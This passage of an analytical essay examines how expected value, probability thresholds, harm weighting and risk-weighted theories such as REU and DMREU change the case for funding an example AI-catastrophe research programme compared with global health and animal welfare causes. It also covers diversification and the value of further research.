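| Ignore events rarer than 1 in 200,000 | 675,000 saved | 900,000 saved |
| Count each life lost to backfire five times | 450,000 lost | 900,000 saved |
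| Require a 1 in 1,000 chance of success | no grant | no grant |

### Accepting tiny chances

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) compares saving one life for certain with funding research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research would almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any guaranteed benefit, it ranks some tiny chance of a large enough benefit higher.

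The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains that Wilkinson sets out the problems facing any theory that is not fanatical, one of which comes from a chain of trades. Most people would trade the certainty of saving one life for a 99% chance of saving ten. They might then accept a 98% chance of saving a hundred, and so on, with each trade multiplying the lives by ten and cutting the probability by 1% of its current value. After 1,146 trades, the probability is 1 in 100,000. Someone who accepts every trade and ranks options consistently must prefer this last gamble to saving one life for certain. Someone who rejects the last gamble has to say at which step a tenfold gain stopped being worth a 1% cut in its probability.

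The main objection to the rule is that its rankings depend most on the least certain numbers. If a programme's mean benefit is infinite, the rule prefers any chance of funding it to every programme with a finite mean, and it cannot rank two programmes whose means are both infinite. Expected value also subtracts backfires from successes one for one, so estimating it requires knowing the backfire rate where the stakes are highest. For the example programme, raising the backfire rate in just the top 0.135% of cases turned the expected gain into a loss.

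### Limits and thresholds

Limiting the value at stake makes every mean finite, which prevents one kind of self-defeating choice. Consider a lottery that saves 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each possibility adds one life to the mean, so the mean is infinite. Someone who maximized expected lives without limit would give up whatever number of lives the lottery delivered, and pay a fee, for a new ticket. They would therefore always pay the fee and end up with the lottery they started with. A commenter on *Why I'm a fanatic* argues along these lines that unbounded maximizing is more prone to such choices than maximizing with a limit.

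However, a funder with a limit of 8 billion lives would rather save 8 billion for certain than have a 99% chance of saving 8 trillion. The cost per life also depends on where the limit is set. The rule does protect against backfire in extreme cases. If the example programme usually backfired when more than 8 trillion lives were at stake, the result with this limit would fall by only 1%.

*Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* traces proposals to ignore very small probabilities to D'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that fanaticism is extremely counterintuitive and that common sense requires a more moderate view. Without some such rule, a stranger who claims magical powers could get your wallet by promising a large enough reward. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* gives this case, known as Pascal's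 mugging, as one reason to consider alternatives to expected value.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one event. The example programme has a 1 in 133,000 chance of success and a 1 in 400,000 chance of backfire. With a threshold of 1 in 200,000, the funder counts the successes and ignores the backfires, which makes the programme look 50% better than it is. If the funder also splits success into separate cases by the number of lives at stake, each case can fall below the threshold, so the funder ignores the whole benefit.

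Requiring a minimum chance of success suits funders who want reasonable confidence that their money will do some good. It also favours testable claims, since a 5% chance of success is much easier to check than a 1 in 100,000 chance. But whether a grant passes depends on its size. A $10 billion project might have a 1% chance of success, while each of the thousand $10 million grants within it has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A funder who required a 1 in 1,000 chance would pay for the whole project but for none of its parts. The rule also doesn't account for backfire, so a project with a 60% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 40% chance of causing one would pass easily unless the funder set a separate limit on that risk.

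### Giving harm extra weight

Many people think it is worse to cause a disaster than to fail to prevent one, so a funder might count harm more heavily than benefit. In the example programme, successes are three times as common as backfires. Counting harm more than three times as heavily as benefit therefore makes the programme look harmful, however many lives are at stake.

This rule can favour an option that leaves the world worse off. Suppose a disaster will kill either 100 or 200 people, with equal probability. Option A saves ten people in both cases, which leaves 90 or 190 dead. Option B causes 89 extra deaths in the milder case and prevents 111 in the worse one, which leaves 189 or 89 dead. B's lower and higher death tolls are each one below A's, and the odds are the same. But a funder who gives harm five times the weight of benefit would choose A, because B has a 50% chance of causing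 89 extra deaths.

The problem arises because the funder judges the difference the grant makes rather than the resulting state of the world. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst states of the world would choose B. These two kinds of risk aversion can also lead to different choices about work on AI catastrophe.

### Rethink Priorities' comparison

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* is a 2023 report by Laura Duffy. It compares existential risk projects with malaria nets, road safety laws and campaigns for farmed hens and shrimp. Besides expected value, it uses four theories:

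- Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. It ranks the possible states of the world from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Setting r(p) = p gives expected value, and a risk-averse person uses a lower r(p).
- Difference-making REU (DMREU) applies the same formula to the difference a grant makes, so achieving nothing counts as a poor outcome and backfire as a worse one.
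- Weighted linear utility (WLU), in the version Duffy uses, also judges the difference made. It gives a gain less weight the larger it is, and a loss more weight the larger it is.
- Expected difference made (EDM) gives a project credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened. It then penalizes uncertainty about that change, giving extra weight to the worst estimates.

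REU and DMREU can lead to opposite conclusions about the same programme. Suppose someone would give up the certainty of saving ten people for a chance of saving 1,000 only if that chance were at least 3%, whereas someone who maximized expected value would require only 1%. The function r(p) = p^1.31 fits the first person's preference. For simplicity, suppose also that the example programme's value at stake is fixed at its mean of 90 billion lives and that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%.

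Under REU, the programme counts as a slight increase in a 90% chance of survival. There, r(p) rises 1.27 times as fast as p, so the programme is worth 27% more than its expected value. Under DMREU, the 1 in 133,000 chance of success counts as only about 1 in 5.4 million, while the 1 in 400,000 chance of backfire counts as 1 in 305,000. The programme therefore counts as losing 280,000 lives. Without the chance of backfire, it would count as saving about 24,000.

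Duffy found that someone using DMREU at this 3% level of risk aversion would reject every existential risk project in her comparison. One was a high-risk project whose effects lasted 10,000 to 100,000 years. Its expected value was at least 100,000 units per $1,000, but it scored below minus 100,000 under moderate DMREU or WLU.

A second analysis by Rethink Priorities counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, and models twelve ways a $100 million project could affect existential risk. The table shows three of these, along with cage-free hen campaigns and the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. The figures are risk-weighted benefits per $1,000, converted from rounded logarithms, and are comparable only within a column.

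| Option | Expected value | DMREU, low aversion | WLU, low aversion | EDM, higher aversion | REU, moderate aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of an effect, 10% of effects harmful | 190 | 2 | 30 | 130 | 25 |
| 90% chance of an effect, 45% of effects harmful | 200 | −60 | −40 | 40 | 25 |
| 20% chance of an effect, 45% of effects harmful | 800 | −500 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
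| Cage-free campaigns | 1,100 | 800 | 600 | 600 | 1,300 |

The first two projects have almost the same expected value, but even a low level of difference-making risk aversion makes the one with more frequent backfires worse than doing nothing. The third project has four times their expected value but is harmful under three of the four risk-averse theories. With lower moral weights for hens, the expected value of the hen campaigns falls from about 1,100 to 73.

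The analysis assumes that a backfire raises the risk by only a fraction of what a success would remove, which favours existential risk work. The example programme's backfires, by contrast, are as large as its successes.

In Clatterbuck's summary of the research, people who most want to avoid the worst outcomes will lean towards existential risk work, while those who want to make a difference, or dislike unknown probabilities, will lean towards global health. The calculation for the example programme is consistent with this as long as survival is more likely than not. But the published REU scores shift the comparison towards global health. The first project in the table is ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets under expected value, but only about equal to them under REU.

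Which outcome is the worst also matters. Clatterbuck points out that humanity might survive for a long time in a terrible state, such as under a cruel dictatorship run with AI. Giving that outcome extra weight could count against preventing extinction. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even strong risk aversion would not justify hastening extinction, because it might be better to reduce the future's dangers directly.

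### Applying several rules at once

The new model behind Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund combines 14 worldviews, each with its own attitude to risk. According to Rethink Priorities, even a small weight on effects more than 500 years away gives funds for catastrophic risks very large scores. Some of the worldviews therefore give those effects no weight, which limits how much the distant future influences the Cross-Cause Fund's allocations.

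Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines attitudes to risk. One gives harm five times its normal weight. Another, for people who distrust optimistic scenarios, gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, 1% weight at the 99th and none above the 99.9th.

The second rule can give very different answers depending on how the modeller applies it. Every success of the example programme lies above the 99.9th percentile of its outcomes. Applying the rule directly to these outcomes removes every success and keeps every backfire, which gives an expected loss of about 230,000 lives. If the modeller instead averages over success and backfire first, then applies the rule to the value at stake, the programme is expected to save about 76,000 lives at $130 each. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the cut-off is a judgement call and that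 a different one would have changed its results. The model does not distinguish between a project that becomes less likely to succeed as funding grows and one that becomes more likely to backfire, although a risk-averse donor would treat them differently.

### Do many small bets average out?

A funder might accept that any single grant will probably fail but expect a large collection of grants to succeed. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that avoiding risk and avoiding unknown probabilities can each be a good reason to divide money between charities. Duffy's comparison does not test this, because it considers one donation at a time.

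The argument works well when each grant has a reasonable chance of success. If 100 independent grants each have a 5% chance of fixing a different security flaw, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds. But a funder would need about 69,000 independent programmes like the one in the example, costing about $690 billion, for an even chance that at least one decides the outcome. A programme that does decide the outcome has a 1 in 4 chance of backfiring.

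The programmes could not all be equally effective, either. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, then 20,000 programmes that each lowered it by 1 in 200,000 would eliminate it. The later programmes would have little risk left to reduce but might still backfire.

Even funding an unlimited number of programmes would still leave great uncertainty about lives saved, because the value at stake is the same for all of them. For one programme, the standard deviation of the benefit is about 57,000 times its mean. As the number of programmes grows, the ratio for their combined benefit falls towards a minimum of 90, the ratio for the value at stake itself. Adding programmes also cannot remove other shared uncertainties, such as whether developers will adopt safety research at all.

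### Spreading money over losses with an infinite mean

When independent losses have infinite means, taking an equal share of several makes a large total loss more likely than taking on one in full. Suppose an insurer can cover either all of one AI company's losses or a tenth of the losses at each of ten similar companies. Each company's loss is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−α).

If the insurer covers all of one company's losses, the chance of paying more than a large amount x is x^(−α). If it covers a tenth of each of ten companies' losses, it will usually pay more than x only if a single company loses more than 10x. For any one company, a loss above 10x is 10^α times rarer than a loss above x, but it can happen at ten companies, so the overall chance is about 10^(1−α) times as high. Dividing the cover therefore doubles the chance of a very large payment when α = 0.7 and cuts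 it by more than a third when α = 1.2.

For independent Pareto losses with the same α of 1 or less, the increase applies at every threshold. Chen and Wang conclude that anyone who prefers smaller losses should avoid dividing the cover, whatever their attitude to risk. Insurers who could trade such losses might swap whole losses but would not share them. The result extends to some kinds of dependence, but dividing the cover would make no difference if all the companies always suffered the same loss.

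For gains, the conclusion is reversed. If independent programmes have benefits with infinite means and cannot do harm, spreading the money makes the total more likely to exceed any given target. If the programmes can also backfire, and their gains and losses are equally heavy-tailed with infinite means, Chen and Wang report that spreading the money can increase the chance of both a great success and a great disaster.

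An upper limit on losses makes the mean finite, so dividing the cover among enough independent companies reduces the risk. The number needed depends on the limit. Suppose α is 0.7 and no company can lose more than 1,000. An insurer that covers a tenth of each of ten companies' losses, instead of all of one company's, is more likely to make moderately large payments but much less likely to make the very largest ones. Its chance of paying more than 50 rises from 6.5% to at least 12%. Its chance of paying more than 500 falls from 1.3% to less than 1 in 30,000, because several companies would have to suffer huge losses together.

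The result for infinite means does not apply to the example programme's value at stake, which has a finite mean and is shared by all programmes. The result applies more naturally to separate AI accidents, if their losses have tails as heavy as those in some estimates of cyber losses.

### Research that could change the decision

A funder could pay for research into the estimate itself instead of making another grant. The first step is to fix each input at its median in turn and recalculate the mean, which shows which input's tail contributes most to it. Suppose the example programme's chance of deciding the outcome also depends on three judgements, each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Fixing any one judgement at its median divides the mean by 2.66, while fixing the value at stake divides it by 90.

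If the inputs depend on each other, the person making the estimate can instead weight each simulated case by its contribution to the mean, then check how far this raises each input's average on a logarithmic scale. In this example, the weighting raises the average by three standard deviations for the value at stake and by 1.4 standard deviations for each judgement.

Research is valuable only if it could change the decision, so the input with the heaviest tail may not be the best one to study. Suppose the funder's alternative is a $10 million grant that would certainly save 10,000 lives. The example programme does worse than this grant if fewer than 2 billion lives are at stake, which has a 59% chance. Knowing the exact value at stake would let the funder switch to the grant in those cases, but switching never gains more than 10,000 lives. On average, it would gain about 4,600 lives, or 1%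 of the programme's expected benefit.

Learning more about the risk of backfire could be worth much more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the programme usually backfires when more than 8 trillion lives are at stake, which would change its expected effect from 450,000 lives saved to 135,000 lost. It still saves 333,000 lives on average, so a funder who maximizes expected value and cannot learn more should fund it. A study that settled the question would have a 20% chance of moving the money to the alternative, which would then do better than the programme by 145,000 lives. The study is therefore worth 29,000 lives for each grant that depends on the answer.

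If the study also costs $10 million, it is worth more than one extra grant to the programme once at least 12 planned grants depend on its result, because 12 × 29,000 is more than 333,000. In general, research is the better use of money when

number of grants affected × chance of changing the decision × average gain from the change

is greater than the benefit of spending the same money on another grant. A study that only partly answers the question is worth less.

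Rethink Priorities similarly argues that when a funder allocates hundreds of millions of dollars, even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on its model. The arithmetic is wrong, since 0.001% of the $200 million budget the model assumes is only $2,000. The improvement would have to be at least 0.5% to cover the $1 million. That is still small when the options differ in cost-effectiveness by factors of ten or more, so the modelling could easily be worth its cost.

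Research into a heavy-tailed input will usually lower the estimate. If a study removed half of the variance in the logarithm of the example programme's value at stake, the mean would have an 86% chance of falling. A typical result would cut the mean from 90 billion lives to about 9.5 billion, raising the cost per life from $22 to about $210. Occasionally the study would raise the mean enormously, and the average over all its possible results would still be 90 billion. A funder should therefore expect most good studies to make such a programme look worse, but should not lower the estimate before seeing the results.
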